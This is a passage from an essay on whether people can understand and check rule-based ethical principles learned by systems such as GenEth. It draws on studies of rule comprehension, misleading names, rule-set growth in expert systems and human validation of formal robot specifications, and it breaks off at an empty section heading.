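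### Game strategies and the cognitive window

Ai and colleagues studied what happens when readers have a useful concept but the rules built on it get longer. In their version of noughts and crosses, players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The central concept is a "pair", which means holding two places in a winning line while the third is empty. The researchers gave this concept to the learning program and explained it to the participants. The program then learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, which the researchers turned into text and pictures.

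The analysis used the 58 of 90 crowd workers whose starting scores were near the average. Half of them learned from examples alone, and half also saw the explanations. Everyone answered 15 questions before the training and 15 afterwards.

| Strategy | Learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better than unaided learners (p = 0.028) |
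| Win in three moves | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two moves | Worse (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with the two bounds of their cognitive window. The first, on complexity, assumes that someone learning a rule searches through the possible rules that would fit, and it measures the size of that search:

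$$
B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}
$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend, $m$ is the number of templates for the form of a clause, $p$ is the number of basic concepts and $j$ is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game $m$ is 4, and $p$ and $j$ are both 2, so each additional clause multiplies the number of possible rule sets by 32. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written accounts of their strategies that crowd workers could manage two clauses and students four, which gives 1,024 possible rule sets for the crowd workers and about a million for the students. The three-move strategy has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. A rule beyond the first bound should do harm, because people learn only part of it and then apply that part.

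The second bound concerns the effort of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person has to process, such as one for each square of the board, and compare the total with that for solving the problem using only the basic rules of the game. A learned rule should not help unless it requires less processing. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because it amounts to looking for a winning move, which people would do anyway. The rule for winning in two moves requires less processing because people can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies. It also has few enough clauses, and it was the only rule that helped.

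A learned rule that exceeds the first bound can therefore leave people worse off than if they had never seen it, while one that fails the second is only unhelpful. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers used two bounds to account for only three strategies and estimated the first bound from the same game they used to test it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because people already knew how to play. A student group for the new game ended up with seven people who saw explanations and two who didn't, too few to show anything.

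The participants' written answers support the general idea, though. People who could describe a strategy well usually chose the right move. Among crowd workers who had seen the explanations, those who described the one-move strategy well got all eight of the corresponding questions right, while those who described it poorly got 25 percent right. Nobody in any group described the three-move strategy well. The link between describing a strategy and choosing the right move resembles the result of the family experiment, where students who could name a relation were also better at applying it. It has the same weakness, since understanding may produce both the good description and the right move.

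The first bound is less of a problem for someone reviewing an ethical principle. The driving principle has five clauses, more than either group's estimated limit, but the reviewer can keep the page open and doesn't have to learn it. The second bound is more of a problem. Most people can decide in a moment whether a car should take over from a drifting driver, while applying the principle to that case takes at least six comparisons. Reaching a verdict with the principle therefore takes more effort than using one's own judgment. The reviewer has to find out which verdict the principle leads to, and their own judgment can't show that, but a tired reviewer will be tempted to rely on it anyway.

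Smoother wording may not remove these limits. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Yet Suffice for Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategy*, Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton (2025) had language models translate learned rules for finding faults in electrical circuits into plain English and invent intuitive names for the concepts in the rules. On two other tasks, the island game and a sorting problem, three models rated explanations produced this way above the fixed templates that researchers had written for earlier studies. Two of those three models had written explanations themselves.

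But the 62 people who studied the models' circuit explanations did no better than the 40 who had none, on circuits or on two related tasks. Another 42 people read brief explanations by experts, and overall they did no better either, though in an exploratory analysis the brief explanations helped people who had started well. The researchers suspect that the models' explanations were too long for the task. Newer models might write better ones, but this result is a reason not to judge an explanation by how clear it sounds.

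### Familiar words for unfamiliar quantities

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL without showing that those parts did what the names implied. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He proposed giving the component a meaningless label, such as G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

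"Respect for driver autonomy" does poorly on this test. In the driving cases, taking control always scores −1 on this duty and leaving the driver alone always scores 1, so a reader who saw the duty labelled "C" would conclude that it records whether the car leaves the driver alone. In ethics, autonomy usually also involves the ability to make a decision, an understanding of what is at stake and freedom from pressure. The driver in Case 2, who drifts in and out of the lane, may be drunk or falling asleep, and many ethicists would think that such a driver's choices deserve less deference. Yet the scores on this duty are the same as for the careful driver in Case 1. A reviewer who reads clause 5 and assumes that the principle allows for the driver's state of mind is adding something the scores do not include.

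"Prevention of imminent harm" also covers varied situations. In Case 3 the harm threatens a passenger who needs a hospital, in Case 4 it threatens people in a car that another vehicle may hit from behind, and in Case 6 it threatens somebody standing in the road. Ethicists might well care whether the person in danger took the risk. The integer doesn't record who would be hurt, so no threshold on it can make that distinction.

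The experiment with familiar names gives little reassurance on this point. "Father" in a Prolog program behaves as fathers do in real families, so students who misread a clause could still get the right answer from what they knew about families. Some of the advantage they gained from familiar names may have come from that knowledge rather than from more accurate reading. With "respect for autonomy", the same habit produces errors wherever the integer doesn't match the ethical concept. The misprinted grandfather program is a small example, because someone who trusts its heading, "grandfather with invented predicate", has no reason to work out that the clause below admits grandmothers.

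Names can also make a rule look as though it contains its own justification. William Clancey examined this problem in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). He was trying to teach medical students with the rules of MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatment for bacterial infections. Muggleton and colleagues cite him for doubting that a flat collection of if-then rules is enough when people other than the author have to modify or teach with it.

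One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is clearly worded but doesn't give its reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. Somebody who doesn't know this can follow the rule but can't tell when to break it, such as when a child will die without the drug. In another of MYCIN's rules, a condition that the patient must be an adult comes before a condition about alcoholism. The age condition is there largely to stop the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, so a reader who looked for a medical reason would misunderstand it.

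GenEth's principles have gaps of both kinds. Clause 4 includes a harm condition because of the drive to hospital, but it mentions neither hospitals nor the ethicist's reasons. The speed threshold of −1 in clause 5 is not based on any judgment in the library, so a reviewer who gives an ethical reason for it will be inventing one.

GenEth has an advantage over MYCIN because a reviewer can trace a clause back to the cases behind it. A description such as "driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital" supplies much of what the clause leaves out. But the library records which action the ethicist preferred but not the reason. Two ethicists could both want the car to leave that driver alone, one because the passenger's life is in danger and the other because the driver knows more about the emergency than the car. They would enter the same integers but could disagree about another case.

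### Why experts need the names anyway

Reviewers still need principles printed with the names of duties rather than letters. An ethicist who saw only columns A to E could not score a new case, and could not object to clause 1 on behalf of the pedestrian, because the objection depends on knowing which column is about lanes and which is about harm. The machine learning researcher Ryszard Michalski similarly wanted learned rules in general to resemble an expert's own descriptions in both structure and meaning, as Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) recall in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. On this view, people who know about medicine or driving, but not about logic, need shared names to take part at all.

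I think this reply succeeds as a defence of having names, but it doesn't show that any particular name is accurate.

Muggleton and colleagues define a name as "public" only relative to a group of people who all already have the concept. "Autonomy" may be public among medical ethicists, who share a technical sense of it, but an engineer on the same review board may take it to mean little more than "not being interfered with". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends that a system which explains its discoveries take account of what each recipient already knows, but a printed principle uses the same words for everyone.

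People may understand a rule better if they learn its concepts in a suitable order. Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Those who first learned the simpler skill of merging two sorted groups understood sorting better than those who learned sorting first. By analogy, a reviewer might do better to study how the ethicist scored autonomy in a few cases before reading any clause that mentions it, although nobody seems to have tested this with ethical rules.

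The ethicist who entered the cases needs such help least, because they chose the scores. The difficulty grows when other people contribute. Suppose a second ethicist adds a case in which the driver is asleep, and scores both actions 0 on autonomy because a sleeping person is not making a choice. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it isn't how the first ethicist used it. GenEth would combine the two sets of scores without any sign of a problem, and the name in the clause would stay the same.

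## How the rule set grows as cases are added

Adding the case of the sleeping driver might not change the driving principle at all. If the car is drifting, taking control is two points better on staying in lane and equal on everything else, including autonomy. Clause 1 already favours taking control, and no clause favours leaving the driver alone, so GenEth would store the case and print the same five clauses. Other cases would force it to add conditions or whole clauses, and a manufacturer with cars on the road will keep finding new cases. A reviewer who can manage five clauses needs to know how many there might be after fifty or five hundred cases.

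### From one clause to five

GenEth rebuilds the whole principle each time the ethicist enters a case. It starts with a single clause that covers everything and raises the thresholds until the clause covers no negative case. If this excludes some positive cases, GenEth builds another clause for those cases in the same way, and it keeps adding clauses until every positive case is covered.

Anderson and Anderson give the results after each of the first four driving cases, and then the final principle.

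| Latest case | Duties | Clauses | Conditions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (driver moves into a clear lane) | 3 | 1 | 1 | The autonomy clause appears |
| 2 (driver drifts) | 3 | 2 | 3 | A lane clause appears; the autonomy clause gains a lane condition |
| 3 (drive to hospital) | 5 | 2 | 3 | Two new duties, no change in the clauses |
| 4 (hay bale) | 5 | 3 | 5 | A collision clause appears; the autonomy clause gains a harm condition |
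| 6 (person ahead), after 5 (speeding) | 5 | 5 | 9 | Harm and speed clauses appear; the autonomy clause gains a speed condition and a stricter harm condition |

Case 2 changed the principle in two places. Leaving the drifting driver alone was the wrong choice, but it was two points better on autonomy, so it satisfied the only existing clause. GenEth excluded it by adding the condition "staying in lane ≥ −1" to that clause. Taking control, the right choice, was two points worse on autonomy and still failed the clause, so GenEth added a second clause to cover it. GenEth raised the lane threshold in the new clause to 1 because the rejected action in Case 1, which was equal to its alternative on lane-keeping, would have met a threshold of −1 or 0.

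Case 3 didn't change the principle because it already gave the ethicist's verdict. Leaving the driver alone satisfied the autonomy clause, and taking control satisfied neither clause. The principle needs no change only when the preferred action satisfies a clause and the rejected one satisfies none. If both actions satisfy a clause, GenEth has to tighten the principle. For example, the swerve around the pedestrian would add a condition to clause 1 without adding a clause. The principle can therefore get harder to read while the number of clauses stays the same.

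There cannot be more clauses than cases, because each case supplies one positive example and GenEth keeps a new clause only if it covers a positive example that the earlier clauses missed. Six cases can therefore produce at most six clauses, and with five duties those clauses can have at most thirty conditions in total. GenEth can find a clause for any case not yet covered by raising every threshold to that case's own differentials, unless the ethicist has elsewhere rejected an action whose differentials are at least as high on every duty. No principle could fit both of those verdicts.

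The driving principle has five clauses, but four of them would still give the right verdict on all six cases in its library. For Case 4, with the hay bale, GenEth added "prevention of collision ≥ 1", although "prevention of imminent harm ≥ 1" would have worked equally well. Case 6 then required the harm clause, which also covers Case 4, so the collision clause was no longer needed. GenEth did not detect this because it sets a case aside as soon as one clause covers it.

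The minimum is four clauses, because a clause that covered any two of Cases 1, 2, 5 and 6 would also have to accept an action that was two points worse on autonomy and equal on everything else, which the ethicist rejected in Case 1. But an ethicist would probably want to keep the collision clause, because no other clause mentions collisions.

The autonomy clause has changed most and is now the longest in the principle. It began with one condition, and every later case except Case 3 either added a condition or made an existing one stricter. A reviewer who last reviewed the clause after Case 1, and approved it then, would have approved a different rule from the final one.

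The principle will probably change further. It now treats 71 percent of the combinations as ties. If an ethicist gave a definite verdict on any of them, the rejected action would already satisfy a clause, and GenEth would have to tighten that clause.

### How large a principle can get

Some rules that take one sentence in English take hundreds of clauses in GenEth's format. An example is "prefer the action with the higher total", which means adding up the duty differentials and preferring the first action if the sum is at least 1. With two duties, X and Y, and differentials from −2 to 2, this rule takes four clauses:

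1. X ≥ 2 and Y ≥ −1
2. X ≥ 1 and Y ≥ 0
3. X ≥ 0 and Y ≥ 1
4. X ≥ −1 and Y ≥ 2

Every combination of differentials that adds up to exactly 1 needs its own clause, with those differentials as its thresholds. For example, a clause that covers an action one point better on X and equal on Y cannot have thresholds above 1 for X and 0 for Y. If either threshold were lower, the clause would also cover an action whose total was 0, which should be a tie. The thresholds must therefore be exactly 1 and 0, and the clause covers no other combination that adds up to 1. Combinations with higher totals need no further clauses, because each meets the thresholds of at least one of these clauses.

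The size of the principle is therefore the number of ways in which whole numbers on the scale can add up to 1. With a third duty, Z, there are 18 ways. If Z is −2, X and Y must add up to 3, which they can do in two ways. If Z is −1, 0, 1 or 2, there are three, four, five and four ways, respectively. The same method gives the other figures below.

| Duties | Range of each differential | Possible combinations | Clauses needed for "prefer the higher total" |
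|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 to 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | −2 to 2 | 125 | 18 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 3,125 | 365 |
| 6 | −2 to 2 | 15,625 | 1,686 |
| 5 | −4 to 4 | 59,049 | 3,900 |

When an ethicist adds a feature or widens a scale to resolve a contradiction, the principle can grow much larger. In this example, going from five duties to six more than quadruples the number of clauses, and doubling the range of all five scales increases it more than tenfold.

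This principle needs 365 clauses, close to the maximum of 381 for five duties with differentials from −2 to 2. GenEth would need at least 365 cases to learn it, because it cannot produce more clauses than cases. With a small library, the number of cases limits a principle's size much more tightly than the number of possible combinations does. A principle learned from twenty cases will have at most twenty clauses, but it may be short only because nobody has yet added the cases that would make it longer.

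Other rules stay short however many cases there are. Suppose an ethicist ranks the duties strictly, with harm first, then collisions, lane-keeping, speed and autonomy, and uses a lower duty only to break ties on the higher ones. This ranking takes five clauses on any scale, with fifteen conditions in total. The first clause is "harm ≥ 1", the second is "harm ≥ 0 and collisions ≥ 1", and each later clause adds one more duty. Principles become long when they involve gradual trade-offs, in which enough of one duty makes up for a loss on another.

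Anderson and Anderson's argument that fixed weights on duties cannot capture ethical judgment does not rule out very large principles. If they are right, ethicists will not judge cases by a simple weighted sum, and a principle of 365 clauses may never arise. But other kinds of rules can also contain many gradual trade-offs.

The six driving cases don't settle the question either, because very different rules fit them. The strict ranking above gives the ethicist's verdict in all six. So does a weighted sum that counts each point of lane-keeping or harm twice and each point of the other duties once. GenEth would need 946 clauses to express that sum on the driving example's scales. Both rules also give the right answer when the driver swerves around a pedestrian, a case the printed principle treats as a tie.

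An ethicist would have to judge a case outside the library to tell the two rules apart, such as an action that is four points better on speed but one point worse on harm. The ranking rejects this action and the weighted sum favours it. Judgments on a few dozen such cases would show whether the principle was moving toward the ranking or the weighted sum. Until those judgments are made, the principle's five clauses are weak evidence of how many it would have if the library were complete.

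### Decision trees and noisy cases

Oates and Jensen (1997) measured how decision trees, another kind of readable model, grow as training examples are added. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, they trained trees on 19 datasets and simplified them with five methods of pruning, which cuts off branches that contribute too little. The trees often grew in proportion to the number of training examples, even when the larger trees were not significantly more accurate. Removing training examples at random often produced much smaller trees that were just as accurate.

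This suggests that a readable model can keep growing after it has stopped learning anything useful. GenEth seems more vulnerable to this than these trees, because it does no pruning and its principle must give the right verdict on every case in the library. If an ethicist scores a case carelessly, GenEth will add a condition or a clause to fit the mistake, and a reviewer will see nothing to distinguish that addition from the others.

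But the comparison is not exact. Datasets for decision trees usually contain many similar examples, and GenEth adds nothing for a case that the principle already gets right. Ethicists also choose their cases, and GenEth's help system encourages them to test the principle's weak points. If they do, each new case is more likely than a random one to add something, so the principle would grow fast, but more of the growth would be useful.

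Anderson and Anderson mention that the program could deal with uncertain cases by attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases behind it. A reviewer could then see which clauses depend on a narrow majority. This would not shorten the principle unless the program could also leave out the weakest clauses.

### Expert systems that kept growing

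The longest records of growing rule sets come from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules written by people. XCON, which configured computer systems for the manufacturer DEC, reached 6,200 rules in seven years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC designed a new rule language for its successor.

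A reviewer would never finish checking an ethical principle like XCON's rule set, because many of the 6,200 rules would be out of date by the time anyone had read them all carefully. Some of XCON's growth must have come from new computers, which have no exact counterpart in ethics. But an ethical principle for cars would also have to change when manufacturers added new actions, such as a warning sound, or when the law changed.

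GARVAN-ES1 is a closer comparison, because it learned from a stream of individual cases and its experts had to agree with its verdicts. It added clinical comments to thyroid test results to help general practitioners interpret them. Richards (2009) notes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that it was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use and its developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and grew to some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. By then it was difficult to maintain.

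That is about eleven rules per diagnosis. A GenEth principle has only one conclusion, that one action is preferable to another, so the comparison is mildly reassuring. But the rules of an expert system also interact. Gaines and Compton point out that small changes to an ordinary rule set can have large effects elsewhere in it, which makes the set much harder to maintain than it looks. GenEth's clauses interact less, because a new clause cannot stop another from applying, but it can turn a clear verdict into a tie by favouring the other action as well.

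The work on GARVAN-ES1 also shows that the number of rules depends on more than the number of cases. Researchers compared several rule sets using 9,514 patient cases, usually building them from 8,000 cases and testing them on the other 1,514.

| How the rules were made | Rules | Errors on the 1,514 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, with each new rule correcting an earlier one | 550 | 2.8% |
| By ID3, a program that learns decision trees | 502 | 2.71% |
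| By Induct, a program that learns rules with exceptions | 195 | 2.31% |

Three rule sets of about the same accuracy therefore differed in size by a factor of almost three. The gap is smaller in conditions than in rules (731 conditions in the handmade set and 478 in Induct's), because the expert wrote shorter rules. Gaines and Compton think the expert tended to make only the smallest distinction needed to correct each error. GenEth's preference for general clauses may have the same effect.

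When Gaines and Compton ran Induct on all 9,514 cases, it produced 174 rules, 21 fewer than from 8,000 cases. So more cases don't always mean more rules, at least for a learner that starts afresh each time and can find a better way to divide up the cases. But the size of the rule set also depends on a setting that controls how much evidence Induct requires before it adds a condition, and Gaines and Compton don't say whether they used the same setting in both runs.

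Adding a case to GenEth's library can never reduce the smallest number of clauses needed to fit the library, provided the ethicist doesn't rescore old cases, because any principle that fits the larger library also fits the smaller one. The number of clauses GenEth outputs could still fall, since it does not always find the smallest set.

### Why the additions do not stop

The rules of the expert system GARVAN-ES1 always needed one more important change, according to a 1989 account by Compton and others that Menzies (1999) describes in *Knowledge maintenance*. Menzies argues that this can happen even when the subject is stable, and cites machine learning research which found that further experience can lead a program to reorganise much of what it has learned.

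Richards explains this with the view behind the later Garvan work, that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them. The justification depends on the context, especially on which other conclusions they need to rule out. A pathologist who sees a new case will mention the features that distinguish it from the last one and leave out many others that matter just as much. The pathologist will mention those only when a later case makes them relevant.

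The ethicist in the driving example did the same, naming collisions, lane-keeping and autonomy as the relevant features of the first two cases. Speed and imminent harm came up only with the drive to hospital, although harm to people was presumably relevant before then. A case with a sleeping driver might lead somebody to add a duty about fitness to drive, and a case with a child in the back seat might lead to another. If Richards is right, even a very careful ethicist could not list all the duties in advance.

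The cases themselves can also change over time. Gaines and Compton had 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990. They divided them into eight successive groups, used Induct to learn rules from each group, and tested those rules on all the others. Rules learned from one group gave the wrong diagnosis for 3.8 to 8.2 percent of the cases in the next group. Rules from the oldest group were wrong for 12.3 percent of the cases in the newest. Errors rose sharply in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures.

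Old cases can become misleading, and a growing library will contain more of them. Doctors can eventually find out that a thyroid diagnosis was wrong, but there may be no such test for an ethical verdict from ten years ago, and ethicists may disagree about whether the verdict was mistaken or the circumstances were different. GenEth lets users edit and delete cases, but the principle has to fit any outdated case that stays in the library. If a new verdict contradicts that case, GenEth will prompt the user for a new feature or a wider scale, and the principle may grow to include a distinction that nobody believes in any more.

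The successors to GARVAN-ES1 grew much larger. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a pathology system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney that went into routine use with about 200 rules and had about 2,000 when it closed four years later. The largest rule set in the commercial version has about 16,000 rules. Another reached 3,000 over eight years and took about 28 hours of work in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. Pathologists take a median of one or two minutes to add a rule. Some of these figures come from the company that sells the software. Paul Compton, who helped invent the method, has a small shareholding in the company.

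These systems are good evidence that experts can extend a very large rule set without losing track of it, because they look at one case at a time and only need to say why it differs from earlier ones. Auditing the whole set is harder. At one minute per rule, reading 16,000 rules would take 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and the reader would still have to work out how the rules combine. A pathologist responsible for upcoming reports may not need to do this, since errors will turn up as cases, but a regulator who has to approve a car before anyone drives it can't wait for errors to appear.

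GenEth's display would become hard to use long before that point. It shows the principle in ordinary language, with each clause under a separate tab, and draws a graph linking cases, features, duties and clauses. This works for five clauses and six cases. With fifty clauses, a reviewer would have to click through fifty tabs to check whether any clause favoured the opposite action.

### The eldercare robot

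The most ambitious application of the Andersons' method is an eldercare robot, described in the slides for *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz. The robot can perceive ten conditions, such as a low battery, a refused medication or a patient who has not moved for a long time. It uses these perceptions to score six actions on seven duties. The actions are to charge its battery, remind the patient about medication, engage with the patient, warn the patient, notify somebody and look for a task. The principle then ranks the actions, and the robot carries out the best one.

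The slides do not print the principle, so they don't reveal how many clauses it has. They do give the scores for one situation, in which the robot decides to remind the patient:

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
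| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All six actions score 0 on the other three duties (preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction and preventing immobility). Reminding scores two points higher than every alternative on honouring commitments, so the single clause "honour commitments ≥ 1" would favour it in all five comparisons. A different clause must prevent the robot from giving reminders when its battery is nearly empty or the patient is in danger, and the slides don't show what that clause would need to contain.

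With seven duties and differentials from −2 to 2, the principle "prefer the higher total" would need 7,875 clauses. But the robot can encounter only a small part of what the scales allow. If each perception is either present or absent, there are at most 1,024 combinations, and many of these are impossible. For example, the battery can't be both low and fully charged. Once ethicists had judged every comparison that could arise, no new case could change the principle. A principle is therefore much more likely to stop growing for a robot with a fixed list of perceptions and actions than for a car on a public road.

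Some of the complexity has also moved out of the principle and into the program that turns perceptions into scores. That program has to score notifying somebody as a two-point violation of the patient's autonomy, for example, and warning the patient as only a one-point violation. Anderson and Anderson similarly want to keep time and probability out of a principle and handle them in the parts of the system that calculate the current scores. This keeps the clauses short, but a reviewer who reads only the clauses will miss those scoring decisions, which can determine what the robot does as much as a threshold can.

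### How large the ethical libraries are

The published case libraries are too small to show whether the number of clauses in a principle would level off or keep rising as cases are added. MedEthEx had four cases, and the driving example has six. Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles in four domains with 28 questions, about 17 of which came from the training cases. Six of those were the driving cases, so the other three domains (medication reminders, treatment decisions, and search and rescue) had about eleven in total.

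Large collections of moral decisions exist, but they are of a different kind. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected roughly forty million decisions from the public about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used part of this collection to improve a readable model of people's choices. They trained a neural network on the same decisions and looked for the dilemmas where it disagreed most with the readable model. When they could see what the readable model was missing, they added a term for it.

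The additions included principles about the sex and age of the people at risk. The researchers also found more specific patterns, such as a tendency to treat criminals as less than fully human and to hold people responsible only from a certain age. The model became more complicated, but it had far fewer than one term per thousand decisions. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to summarise a large body of moral judgments in a form people can read.

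The Moral Machine model is weaker evidence about GenEth. It only had to predict what people tended to choose, so it could get many individual decisions wrong, while a GenEth principle has to agree with every case in its library. The model also adds up the effects of its terms, so a new consideration often takes one more term, whereas in a GenEth principle it can require a change to every clause. The public's choices also differ from verdicts that ethicists have agreed on after discussing a case.

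A direct test would not be hard to design. Ethicists could judge several hundred cases in one domain, using the same duties and scales, while researchers recorded the number of clauses and conditions after every case. Repeating the count with the cases in a different order would help show how much of the growth came from the ethics and how much from the way GenEth sets covered cases aside. If the count levelled off at twenty or thirty clauses, a patient reviewer could still read the whole principle. Anderson and Anderson have already published the first four steps of such a record, in which the principle grew from one clause to three.

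## Whether reviewers notice a wrong rule

Even if a principle stopped growing at twenty or thirty clauses and a reviewer read them all, one clause could still be wrong. The reviewer could apply every clause correctly without noticing the error.

Applying a clause is arithmetic, so anyone can check the result. Anderson and Anderson paired Case 1 with the fourth clause of the driving principle and Case 5 with the fifth, which is the wrong way round. The table shows the arithmetic for both cases. The five numbers are the differentials for collisions, lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and harm.

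| Case | Clause 4 (speed ≥ 1, harm ≥ −1) | Clause 5 (lane, autonomy, speed and harm all ≥ −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | Fails, because speed is 0 | Applies |
| Case 5: (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) | Applies | Fails, because autonomy is −2 |

The slip survived publication, but it changes none of the principle's verdicts.

A reviewer can't tell from this kind of arithmetic whether clause 1 (staying in lane ≥ 1) should be in the principle. Nothing in the library counts against the clause, so a reviewer has to think of a counterexample, such as swerving around a pedestrian, to object to it.

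### What the ethicists' agreement measured

Anderson and Anderson compared ethicists' verdicts with the system's in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered the 28 multiple-choice questions, and their answers agreed with the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88 percent. On 11 of the questions, at least one ethicist disagreed with the system, but the majority agreed with it on all 28.

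This result is promising, though the percentage somewhat overstates how well the system did. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. Only eleven of the questions tested the principles on cases outside the training set.

The ethicists did not read the clauses, so the test could miss problems like the one in clause 1. Eight questions were about driving: the six cases in the library, a driver mildly over the speed limit, and a hay bale with no mention of a vehicle close behind. Lane-keeping seems to matter in only one of these, the case of the drifting driver, and nobody is in danger there. If GenEth had produced a safer version of clause 1 with a condition on harm, the ethicists' answers would almost certainly have matched the system's just as often.

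Adding dilemmas would help, but slowly. If a principle gives a wrong verdict in one situation out of a hundred, eleven new dilemmas drawn at random would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a situation. An ethicist who had read clause 1 could examine the swerve directly, which is the main reason to have reviewers read the rules.

The 17 answers that differed from the system's are also hard to interpret. Anderson and Anderson believe that agreement would improve if they reworded the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly, and they may be right. But an ethicist might also disagree because a clause is faulty, and the way to find out is to show the ethicist the clause.

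### Judging a robot's rules

The closest experiments on reviewing rules come from robotics. A *formal specification* is a set of precise rules that a robot's plans must satisfy. Software can often check whether the plans satisfy the specification, but people have to judge whether the specification captures what they want, which engineers call *validation*. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from mistakes in carrying them out.

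In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people validate specifications. Of their 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to write and check specifications. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating what must hold throughout a period or at some point during it. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed losing plans. Each participant judged 30 specifications and earned more for each right answer.

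Participants got 45 percent right on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33 percent, but calling every specification valid would have averaged about 50 percent, because half of them were valid. People who rejected an invalid specification for the wrong reason got no credit, so some participants may have been better at telling valid specifications from invalid ones than their scores suggest.

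The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average. Participants judged valid specifications correctly significantly more often than not, but most of their judgments were wrong when a specification allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer would make the same mistake with clause 1 by picturing the drifting driver, seeing that the car should take control, and moving on to clause 2.

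Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the poor results. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. The length and nesting depth of the specifications made no significant difference either, although errors rose slightly with both.

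Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications of this kind. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors, and the designers of induced ethical rules have not done such testing either.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance by having them work through examples. They recruited 55 adults and used a simpler game, in which a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

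A control group only read the specifications. The other participants had to draw routes for the robot before answering: three that obeyed the specification and won if they wanted to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost if they wanted to call it invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked that the routes obeyed the specification. The table excludes four participants who thought aloud, and the accuracy and time figures also exclude those who gave up.

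| Group | Average accuracy | Average time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes | 4 of 17 |
| Drew routes, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes | 3 of 18 |
| Drew routes, program checked them | 67% | 40 minutes | 1 of 16 |

All three groups did better than the 50 percent expected by chance but did not differ significantly from one another. With only 13 to 15 people left in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even so, participants who drew routes took about twice as long and scored at most a few points higher.

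In the group without checking, 34 percent of the routes participants drew broke the specification. Participants who drew their routes correctly were more likely to give the right answer when the specification was valid, but less likely to when it was invalid. Those who drew correct routes but approved an invalid specification had understood what it allowed and found some ways to win. Some of those who rightly rejected a specification did so because of a route that it did not allow.

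A reviewer can therefore read a wrong rule correctly and still approve it, while another can reject a wrong rule because they misread it. On comprehension tests such as those of Muggleton and colleagues, the first reviewer would score well and the second poorly.

The bias toward approval may not be general. In the 2024 experiment, participants' accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. The two experiments used different games, specifications and answer choices, so it is hard to say why the bias appeared in only one.

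A GenEth principle is in some ways easier to review than these specifications, because it compares two actions at a time and the reviewer doesn't have to imagine a robot moving around a grid for 30 steps. But the participants had the advantage of knowing exactly what counted as winning. An ethicist who imagines a new dilemma has to decide what the right verdict is before checking whether the principle gives it.

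One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and checked whether the specification would allow it. A reviewer of the driving principle could usefully do the same by imagining a car that is trying to hit a pedestrian and looking for a clause that supports this. Clause 1 does so whenever the pedestrian is standing in the car's lane and the car can only get around them by leaving the lane.

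### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

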